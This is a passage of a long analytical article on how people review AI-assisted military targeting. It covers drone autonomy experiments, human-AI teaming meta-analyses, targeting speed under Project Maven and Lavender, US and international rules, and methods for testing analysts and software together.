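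Experiments have found low limits on how many vehicles one operator can manage. Rebensky and colleagues cite research in which operators tracked targets better with two vehicles but had difficulty managing three or more. In another simulation they cite, controlling four vehicles pushed the operator's workload above an acceptable level for most of the mission. Cook and Smallman reported in 2013 that earlier attempts to give each operator more vehicles, including one with the Predator drone, had limited success. Newer drones need less help with flying, but these older results still suggest that an armed force should test a proposed ratio of vehicles to operators under pressure before it cuts the number of operators.

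### Four levels of autonomy in a drone simulator

Rebensky and colleagues then tested whether a different division of labour would make four drones manageable. They analysed results from 41 people, each of whom completed four five-minute missions over a simulated desert town. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers along four routes. Participants had to ensure that each soldier was correctly marked as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a route without enemies for a convoy.

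Each mission used a different level of autonomy, and the order varied. At the manual level, the software found soldiers but did not label them. At the advice level, it suggested a label, but the participant had to select one. At the consent level, it selected the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. At the veto level, it marked each soldier and filed the result, which the participant could change afterwards.

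The software was programmed to miss two of 26 targets in each mission and, except at the manual level, to mislabel two of the 24 it found. Participants could take their own photographs of soldiers it missed.

| Level | Targets correct | Workload score | Stress score | Wrong routes chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 of 41 |
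| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 of 41 |

Participants did significantly better at the consent and veto levels, with less stress and a lower workload. Advice barely helped them compared with the manual level, apparently because they still had to classify every soldier themselves. Bainbridge describes a similar result from 1980, in which computer advice made performance worse because operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

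The overall scores don't show an important difference between consent and veto. At the veto level, participants left the largest share of the software's wrong labels uncorrected and found the smallest share of the soldiers it had missed. Rebensky and colleagues therefore recommend leaving detection to the software but requiring a person's consent for identification. The route choices fit this less well, since nobody chose a wrong route at the advice level, but the numbers are small enough that this could be chance.

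The gain from human supervision was also modest. On its own, the software would have marked 22 of 26 targets correctly (about 85%). When the software needed their consent, people raised this to 89%, roughly one more target per mission, although there were four mistakes to correct.

More than half the participants had no experience with drones, and a five-minute mission is too short for attention to decline much. Over a whole shift with rare targets, people might check even less at the veto level, but this experiment could not show that. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manual photographs were unusual. Excluding outliers is common, but here it may have removed people who relied on the software far too much or too little.

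### Moving tasks during a shift

A fixed division of labour takes no account of fatigue. An analyst who is more accurate than the software at the start of a shift may be less accurate after four hours, so it could make sense to move some tasks to the software and return them later.

Mobility Engineering's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a program for the US Air Force that would move surveillance tasks between an analyst and automation. Mary Frame and Alan Boydstun of the Wright State Research Institute built the "Autonomous Manager," which assigns tasks based on how well each is going and on physiological signs of the analyst's workload.

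They tested the manager's rules in simulated scenarios, including some in which average performance varied widely. The simulations suggested that the manager could still improve performance in noisy or chaotic conditions. The analysts were simulated, however, so this result depends on how closely they resembled real people.

It is hard to know when to switch from the analyst to the software. Suppose the software labels 80% of images correctly all day, while an analyst starts at 90% and falls to 75%. The manager should switch when the analyst drops below 80%, but nobody knows the right answers for live images, so it has to estimate the analyst's accuracy from indirect signs. A racing heart, for example, could mean that the analyst is overloaded or has just found a launcher. Inserting images with known answers would give better evidence, but would take some of the analyst's time.

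Handovers also take time and can cause mistakes. Bainbridge notes that operators in industrial plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An analyst who receives a half-finished track without that preparation may misread it. The system has to make clear who is responsible for each task. Confusion about this may have contributed to the Patriot shootdown of a US Navy jet in 2003, and a program that reassigns tasks automatically could cause the same confusion several times a day.

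### When combinations beat the better of the two

Adding a person to a system, or software to a team, does not necessarily improve its results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect.

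Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

A study they discuss shows both patterns with the same experimental design and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
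|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to follow the AI. People who could barely spot fake reviews had little basis for overruling the AI. If this applies to surveillance, the analysts who identified 84% of objects when Maven identified 60% were well placed to benefit from its help. As the software improves, their review of its output could start to reduce accuracy, unless they have evidence that the software lacks.

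The average applies only to the designs that researchers tested. In more than 95% of cases, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments, the true effect could easily be zero or negative. Combinations of people and AI also did worse in decision tasks, where participants chose from set options, than in creative tasks, and most surveillance work is closer to decision tasks.

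In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise two years later for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

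The second comparison in the 2026 analysis rests on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The agreement between the two analyses is still impressive, given how much AI changed between them. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. The new finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers checked only small samples of what the AI agents had done.

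Surveillance cannot always be left to whichever is more accurate alone, people or software. People may identify objects more accurately but be unable to examine a million images, and software that is more accurate than people still cannot take legal responsibility for a strike. When a person must approve each target, the useful comparison is between different ways of involving that person. The evidence so far favours giving people work for which they have better information than the software, such as establishing who is using a building, over asking them to repeat its judgement of the same image.

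### What the screen has to show

Whichever workflow an organisation chooses, the reviewer needs enough information to disagree with the machine's output. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, sets out general requirements for such systems. It calls for displays that show where information came from, how uncertain it is, and the limits of the technology. It also says that people must be able to stop, redirect or override the automation, because they remain accountable for the result.

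A report of a possible tank could meet these requirements or fail them:

| What the reviewer needs | Poor display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Multiple sources" | One satellite image and one report based on that image |
| Age | "Updated today" | Image taken 9 hours ago; site record last checked against an image in 2019 |
| Uncertainty | "T-72, 0.91" | In tests on snowy images, 6 in 10 labels with this score were correct |
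| Rejection | One click to accept, a form to reject | One click each for "accept", "reject" and "cannot tell" |

The display should also say so when nobody has tested the software in conditions like the present ones.

Making it easy to reject the system's suggestion takes more than adding a button. The consent level in the drone experiment saved effort by selecting a label in advance, but this also made agreeing quicker than disagreeing. That may be worthwhile when an operator has to mark 24 soldiers in five minutes. Before a strike, the software should probably not preselect an answer. Requiring a written reason for every acceptance is unlikely to guarantee attention, since Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are.

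A rejection also has to reach everyone who uses the information. The 2019 note about the school in Minab did not reach all of them. The system should correct or suspend the shared record, alert anyone who has already used it, and keep the original entry so that others can check the correction.

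## Choosing between speed and judgement

Even a well-designed screen is of little use to a reviewer who has only seconds to look at it. How long reviewers get depends largely on how fast their commanders want targets, and the US military has been trying to get them much faster.

### How much faster targeting has become

In exercises, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET based this comparison on interviews and one exercise it observed in June 2023, but published no timings or error counts. In Katrina Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article, a targeting officer in the corps estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a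 tenfold increase over what was possible before.

The gains range from less than threefold to a hundredfold because the figures measure different things. The officer's estimate covers one person's approvals, while the comparison with 2003 covers a whole staff, many of whom probably spent their time moving information around. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that targeting used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Replacing that work means far fewer people are needed, but it doesn't make anyone's judgement faster.

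Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. Converting these rates into time shows how little of it each target would get:

| Rate | Average time |
|---|---|
| One officer approves 30 targets an hour | 2 minutes each |
| One officer approves 80 targets an hour | 45 seconds each |
| 20 people make 1,000 decisions an hour | 72 seconds of one person's time each |
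| One commander approves all 1,000 | 3.6 seconds each |

The 72 seconds would have to cover everything the cell does. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all looked at every target, each would have an average of 24 seconds.

The average time per decision can also be misleading, because some decisions are easy. Suppose the 20 people dismissed 900 of the hour's 1,000 candidates in 20 seconds each. That would leave nine minutes of one person's time for each of the other 100. Quick dismissals can miss real targets, but they don't cause the death of anyone wrongly listed. A goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is therefore less alarming if most of them are rejections, but CSET doesn't report how many are.

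The total for Iran works out at one target every 86 seconds, but the rate of strikes does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the targets, because staff had selected many of them before the war began.

None of these figures includes accuracy. Suppose 2% of an officer's approvals are wrong at either speed. With a fixed list of 240 targets, the officer makes about five mistakes whether the work takes three hours or eight. But an officer who works at the faster speed for the full eight hours approves 640 targets and makes about 13 mistakes. The effect of speed on the number of mistakes therefore depends partly on whether commanders use the saved time to attack more targets.

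The number of targets struck is also a poor measure of military success. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed against Iran even with the help of AI.

### What the rules require

The main US rule on the subject, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision or maximum number of targets per person.

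Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it is unclear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats explained that the right level depends on circumstances such as the weapon's function, where it operates, how it might fail and how much time is available.

Accepting lack of time as a reason for a hasty review is a problem for anyone trying to limit the pace of targeting. An incoming missile leaves a crew little time whatever its commander wants, but a commander who demands 1,000 decisions an hour creates the time pressure by choice. If both kinds of pressure count equally, a headquarters can justify a hasty review by pointing to a schedule it set itself.

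Because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, it may cover a missile aimed at a target from Maven's list but not the software that suggested the target. But according to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system and expected that "all this stuff will become automated". If the Pentagon's lawyers also considered Maven a weapons system, it would need to meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgement.

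The directive also does not prohibit any particular weapon, Michael Horowitz told reporters when the Pentagon issued the current version (Breaking Defense, 2023). Horowitz was the official in charge of the policy and is a co-author of the nine-country experiment on automation bias.

#### Changes in 2026

American policy has since moved further towards speed. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considered moving too slowly a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, which might not always do what its users intended. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Hegseth also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider earlier restraints.

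*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. It also calls for yearly reviews, so that the rules keep up with AI, and for systems that operate within the chain of command. Neither instruction specifies how much time a person should have to judge a target.

A Senate committee tried to define human judgement more precisely that month. Its draft defence bill would require systems to let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control, and to record how targets were selected. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. These records could show how quickly people approve targets and how often they reject them, which is more than outsiders know now. But the same committee urged the Pentagon to use the technology as much as possible, and the House version of the bill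 gives the Pentagon more discretion.

#### British and international rules

The British policy, Joint Service Publication 936, dates from November 2024 and requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website. It covers AI throughout British defence, including both weapons and software that only recommends targets. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both phrases are as open to interpretation as the American one, and neither policy sets a minimum review time.

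On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

Even if the rules are binding, they may do little about the speed of targeting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, explains that the UN's definition covers only a system that both selects and strikes a target. Maven selects possible targets and leaves the strike to people using other weapons, so it would fall outside the definition even if those people approved everything it suggested.

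### Why missile defence is different

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the armed forces field it. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including those that protect an occupied base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must supervise these weapons, which may select only objects, such as missiles, as targets, and not people.

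An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second, first detected 25 kilometres away, arrives in 83 seconds. The crew might manage to approve one interception in that time. If 20 missiles arrive together, an officer who takes 45 seconds to approve each interception would need 15 minutes.

The evidence is also better than in most strikes. A fast object heading straight for a ship can be identified by how it moves, whereas a building looks the same whether soldiers or children are inside. A false alarm often wastes only an interceptor, while a missed missile can sink the ship.

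People still exercise judgement, but earlier. A commander decides when to switch on automatic mode, which directions it covers and which kinds of object it may engage. This works only if those settings fit the airspace. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft that the system had mistaken for missiles, and the crews had no time to correct a bad setting during an engagement.

Planned strikes lack nearly all these features. A headquarters building will still be there tomorrow, and its defenders are not about to kill anyone in the next 83 seconds, so waiting a day to check who uses it usually does little harm. Missile defence is therefore a poor precedent for approving planned targets in under a minute, although the same force may use similar software for both.

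### The case for speed

Many targets allow less time for confirmation than a building but more than an incoming missile. A mobile launcher, for example, may leave its site within the hour and could then fire from somewhere else. Slow confirmation can therefore lead to deaths, including civilian deaths if the launcher is aimed at a city.

A simple model shows how much time matters. Suppose launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a launcher is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/30). If everything except the final approval takes 10 minutes, changing the time for approval has a small effect:

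| Other steps | Approval | Launcher still there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 67% |
| 10 minutes | 45 seconds | 70% |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 79% |

Cutting the officer's approval time from two minutes to 45 seconds would catch three more launchers in every 100. Halving the time for all the other steps would catch 12 more and leave the officer the full two minutes.

The war in Ukraine shows why armies want faster processes. Ukraine was outnumbered and could not have made up for missed opportunities with more artillery. The 18th Airborne Corps gave Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets, which it called "points of interest". These were only leads, and Ukrainian commanders decided what to strike. Kraus reports that on some days the corps passed on 70 with Maven's help, and on its busiest day 267, an average of one every five and a half minutes. These figures do not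 show how many of the leads were correct.

Opponents also affect the pace. If one side can find and attack a gun battery in five minutes and the other needs an hour, the slower side will lose most of its artillery duels. Donahue told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this". This argument is persuasive for artillery duels and air defence, but much less so for a list of buildings that one side plans to attack on the first day of a war it is starting.

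Pierson argues that institutions are now holding the technology back, since analysts still scan most imagery by hand. People who search by hand also miss things, so a slow process is not necessarily careful. Analysts who spend their time scanning images of empty desert may have less left for the hard cases.

But institutions have also been slow to develop doctrine on confidence scores, which is a reason to improve that doctrine before speeding up decisions. Officers who do not know what a score of 0.91 means are unlikely to work it out in 45 seconds. Changing how agencies search for targets is therefore easier to defend than changing how commanders approve them.

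### The case for slower review

Critics have focused on what the person at the end of the process does. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The following week, three senators called for investigations into reported failures of AI used by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. They warned that bad data, or false claims produced by an AI model, could get people killed (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026).

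Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been reviewing obvious tanks, in which case fast approval was reasonable, but it would be much harder to justify for buildings.

Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions does not make the machine safe. His main example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine. It often stopped with unclear error messages that seldom meant anything, so operators learned to press a key and carry on, sometimes dozens of times a day. When the machine malfunctioned, they pressed the key as usual. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

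The comparison with targeting is imperfect, because the Therac-25's operators had no easy way to see the dose a patient had received, whereas a targeting officer can at least look at the image. But in both jobs, nearly every confirmation is routine. If one recommendation in 50 is bad, an officer who reviews 80 an hour has a chance to catch a mistake about every 38 minutes.

A fast process can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Suppose a database fault makes some civilian buildings look like barracks, and analysts take six hours to discover it. In that time, one officer would have approved 180 targets at the slower rate and 480 at the faster one. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, observes that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly after an attack gravely harms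 civilians. It adds that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. A pause would be awkward in a battle, but would have been easier in a campaign against fixed targets such as the school in Minab, where little depended on striking that day.

Slower review helps only if people use the extra time to get separate evidence, for example by taking a new picture, calling someone who knows the area or finding out when anyone last checked the record.

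### What the Air Force's experiments measured

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Battle managers solved simulated problems with and without software from several companies. In the second experiment, they chose aircraft or other weapons to use against targets they had already been given.

The Air Force reported that the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams working without it, with a similar error rate. In the third experiment, people working without software took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best software reached 97% and was up to 90% faster, which would mean about two minutes.

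These results seriously challenge the idea that speed always reduces quality. The people were slower and also produced worse plans, perhaps because they had to track fuel, distances and weapons for many aircraft at once, which is the kind of calculation computers do well.

The comparison somewhat overstates the software's performance, because the 97% figure is for the best product rather than the average one. A Space Force general who discussed the experiments in September 2025 was also more cautious, saying that not all of the machine's plans were viable. It may take a specialist to notice that a plan sends an aircraft with the wrong sensor into bad weather.

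Reviewing more options can take up the time that the software saved. In the second experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or some 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem. In practice the software would have to pick a few to show, so the person would be choosing from a list that the machine had already narrowed.

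The experiments also tested planning rather than confirmation. The battle managers had to work out how to attack a target but did not have to check whether it was really a school. The results therefore support automating the matching of weapons to targets, which can be redone if a plan fails. They provide no evidence that people can confirm targets faster without making more mistakes.

### The dispute over Lavender

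The shortest reported review times come from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a program that rated Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he did not name, told him that early in the war Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army had approved its use after a check of several hundred cases found it about 90% accurate.

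One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that the database only helped analysts compare intelligence from different sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to establish that it was lawful.

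The two accounts may describe different things, since the military stated what its rules required and the officers described what they and their colleagues did during a period of intense bombing. Practice could also have varied between units. A twenty-second check at one stage could have been followed by a longer one, such as an assessment of who else was in the house, although the officers described those later checks as weak too. Records of when reviewers opened and approved each file would probably settle the question, but the military has not published them.

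If the officers are right, the content of the check was at least as worrying as its length. With an accuracy of 90%, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who did not belong on it. Checking that each target was a man could remove the women, since the armed groups' fighters were men. But however long an officer spent on it, that check would not catch a male police officer, a militant's male relative or a man who had been given a militant's old telephone, all of whom Abraham's sources mentioned as possible errors.

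The 90% figure is also uncertain. It depends on who counted as a member of an armed group, and some of the officers said the definition was loose. A sample taken before the war's busiest weeks might not represent the names added later, when the army lowered the score a person needed to be listed.

Lavender is therefore weak evidence about how long a proper review takes. It is better evidence, though still disputed, that an army under pressure can keep human approval as a formal step while removing almost everything that made it useful.

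### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of AI targeting often argue that it will protect civilians as well as save time. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tests this with figures from Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties. Project Maven's software arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared American strikes in the two years before and after, and Bot Mutiny gives the totals:

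| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike.

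The increase in deaths per strike is less certain. Only about nine strikes in the first period and just over 30 in the second harmed civilians, so the increase could easily be due to chance. A single attack that kills many people can also change the average considerably. The numbers are also minimums and depend on whether anyone reported the deaths.

Maven's contribution is even harder to judge because the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". According to Semafor, the government also let lower levels of command authorise strikes.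 Either change could have increased strikes and deaths without any software.

The dates make the comparison even less clear. The new rules applied during roughly the last nine months of the "before" period, so it mixes strikes made under strict and loose rules. Maven was not always in use during the "after" period, because the troops in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. A better comparison would separate the months before March 2017, the months between the new rules and Maven's arrival, and the time when the troops used the software. It would also need to identify the strikes in which Maven played a part, information the Pentagon rarely discloses.

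Shabibi acknowledges these limits and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the figures could not have revealed a modest benefit. If the software had prevented one death in ten, the effect of the new rules would have hidden it.

The case is most useful as a warning that saved time can go into carrying out more strikes. Maven's aims included finding more targets and attacking them sooner, and the looser rules allowed commanders to act on more of what they found. If strikes more than double, the average number of civilian deaths per strike must fall by more than half to keep the total from rising.

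### Saving time without shortening deliberation

CSIS claims that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, because people still check the AI-produced labels, but it offers no measurement of their judgement. It quotes Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, as saying that before the software, people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. This was a recollection by someone with an interest in the programme, and the real share must have varied, but it shows that most of the time saved could come from data collection.

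Suppose a case used to take 100 minutes, divided in Cukor's proportions, and software makes the collection of data ten times faster:

| | Collecting | Analysing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 97 min | 3 min | 100 min |
| Faster collection only | 9.7 min | 3 min | 12.7 min |
| Faster collection, half the analysis | 9.7 min | 1.5 min | 11.2 min |
| Faster collection, twice the analysis | 9.7 min | 6 min | 15.7 min |

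Faster collection alone makes the whole process almost eight times as fast. Halving the analysis time as well saves only another minute and a half. A commander could instead double the analysis time and still finish more than six times as fast as with the original process.

Collection involves some judgement. An analyst who retrieves a record by hand may notice that it is ten years old, but could miss its age on a crowded map unless the display shows each record's date.

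Several other steps can go faster without giving anyone less time to think. Software can check the no-strike list, calculate a weapon's effects and find the nearest suitable aircraft in seconds. It can also send a case to the lawyer, the intelligence analyst and the specialist in civilian harm at the same time. If each needs five minutes, they finish in five minutes instead of 15. But the lawyer may then give advice before the analyst discovers a problem, so the other reviews have to reopen whenever a new fact emerges.

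Staff can do much of the work before a crisis by updating the records of bridges, bases and headquarters in peacetime. When a commander wants to attack, they then need to check only what has changed. They cannot prepare a record for a launcher that nobody has seen before, but the earlier work leaves analysts more time to examine it.

Employing more reviewers is another way to keep the pace without rushing them. Making 1,000 decisions an hour, with one person spending ten minutes on each, would take about 167 people working without a break. That is eight times the size of the 20-person cell in the exercises, but less than a tenth of the size of the one in 2003. An army that insists on 20 people is choosing to save staff as well as time. It may have good reasons, since qualified reviewers are scarce and a small headquarters is easier to hide from enemy missiles.

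Finally, a force can begin moving before the decision to attack is complete. An aircraft can fly towards a suspected launcher while analysts check the target, and some missiles can change course or abort in flight. If the flight takes eight minutes, the analysts gain eight minutes without delaying the attack. For this to work, someone must have the authority to cancel the strike, and the link to the weapon must survive the enemy's jamming. The people checking the target must also be willing to call off an attack already under way.

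## Testing the people and the machine together

Before a war, an armed force can test its analysts with the software they will use, to learn whether they would notice a mistake in time to cancel a strike. But most published figures are separate scores for people and software, as in the Army tests where analysts identified 84% of objects and Maven about 60%.

Separate scores for the software and the reviewer do not show how accurate they will be together. Suppose the software labels 90% of images correctly, the reviewer labels 80% correctly without it, and they never make a mistake on the same image. They would then disagree about 30% of the images. Their combined accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if the reviewer always chose the wrong answer in these cases, to 100%, if the reviewer always chose the right one.

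People may also work differently when they have an AI teammate. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that had a supposed AI member, secretly controlled by a human expert. The teams with the supposed AI did worse, and the gap widened as the task got harder. The AI label may not have been the only cause, because the expert may have communicated less naturally in that role. Testing the expert's skill alone would not have predicted the result.

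CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

### The nurse experiment

The clearest measurement of this problem comes from medicine. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They worked in one of four ways: without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting important vital signs, or with both. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good ratings were high for emergency patients and low for the others.

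Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than they did without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the percentages measure changes in the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and of other cases. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies three points higher on average. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% loss would close it. A 120% loss would reverse it, so participants would be slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

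The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, so each could have made up for the other's weaknesses. Instead, misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those easy cases. Further analysis suggested that nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

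An average would hide most of this. Suppose accurate predictions improve nurses' performance by 60%, misleading ones reduce it by 108%, and 5% of predictions are misleading. Average performance would still be about 52% better than without AI. A hospital that saw only this average would not know that, in one case out of 20, its nurses lost all ability to recognise an emergency.

Nearly all the participants in the experiment were students, and the dozen nurses were too few to show whether experience helps. The researchers are developing software for this kind of test, which they call Joint Activity Testing, so they have an interest in showing that it is needed.

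Other experiments have gone better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, but people using it generally did better than either alone. They caught most of its mistakes, although they sometimes accepted a wrong answer where unassisted people got it right. The results may differ partly because reviewers can often check a legal requirement against a document, whereas a patient's risk is a prediction.

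### The nearest military experiments

There seems to be no published military equivalent of the nurse experiment. Kahn and colleagues deliberately gave West Point cadets wrong advice, but only about simple pictures of aircraft.

The Air Force's DASH experiments were closer to real work. In the third experiment, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain planned simulated battles with software from seven teams. The Air Force published success rates for people alone and for software alone, but none for people using the software.

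Henley says in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the operators came to trust the software more as the experiment went on. One operator called some of its plans "80% solutions", so people still had something to correct. But the organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from an AI model), so the experiment could not show whether operators who had learned to trust the software would notice one.

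*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) tested teams working with drones in virtual reality and reported results separately for trials in which the AI's cue was correct. In those trials, a majority vote was right 91.7% of the time in teams of two and 99% in teams of eight. Such figures would be a poor guide to performance against an enemy who uses decoys to produce false cues.

### Running a joint test

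Suppose an agency wants to know whether new software helps its analysts find missile launchers. The testers begin by defining the task and how bad each kind of error is. In the earlier search of 100,000 tiles, lowering the software's threshold found about four more launchers but added 200 false reports. The change is worthwhile only if missing a launcher is more than 50 times as bad as a false report. The testers should agree on this ratio before they see any results, because otherwise they could choose one that favours the product they prefer.

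Next they collect images from places and seasons that the training data did not cover. Software can perform much worse on new images, as the landmine software did when its recall fell from 93% to 24% on separately collected photographs. Dividing one collection at random is not enough, since images of the same base could end up in both the training and test sets.

The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI (DoD, 2024) requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the other data and that developers never see. The test set must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs.

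The testers then compare people alone, software alone and both together on the same images. Reviewers may remember images they have already seen, so the testers can split the images into two sets. Half the reviewers judge set A without the software and set B with it, and the other half do the reverse. This balances differences in skill between reviewers and in difficulty between the sets. The testers should also vary which condition comes first, because people improve with practice and then get tired. The reviewers should be the analysts who will use the system, working with their normal screens and records.

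The test also needs enough cases in which the software is wrong. Software with 95% accuracy makes only about ten mistakes in 200 images, so the testers may want to add more. They then have to adjust the results for how often the software is wrong in use. For example, a reviewer might correct 60% of wrong labels and mistakenly change 3% of correct ones:

| | In a test where half the labels are wrong | In use, where 5% are wrong |
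|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50% | 5% |
| Wrong after review | 21.5% | 4.9% |

The same reviewer reduces the number of errors by more than half in the test but hardly at all in use, because correct labels are far more common in use and the reviewer wrongly changes some of them. The real result could be even worse, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The added cases should be mistakes the software has actually made, because invented ones may be too easy to spot.

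Next, the testers can add time pressure by repeating the test, first with two minutes per image and then with 45 seconds. They can also run part of it at the end of a full shift.

Such results could also inform legislation. In April 2026, ARI, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. It based the figure partly on a study of how quickly drivers of automated cars can understand what is happening around them. Testing officers and the system together at several speeds would give better evidence of how long an officer needs to judge a target.

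Finally, the testers report the results for each condition as well as the average. Here is a hypothetical set of results:

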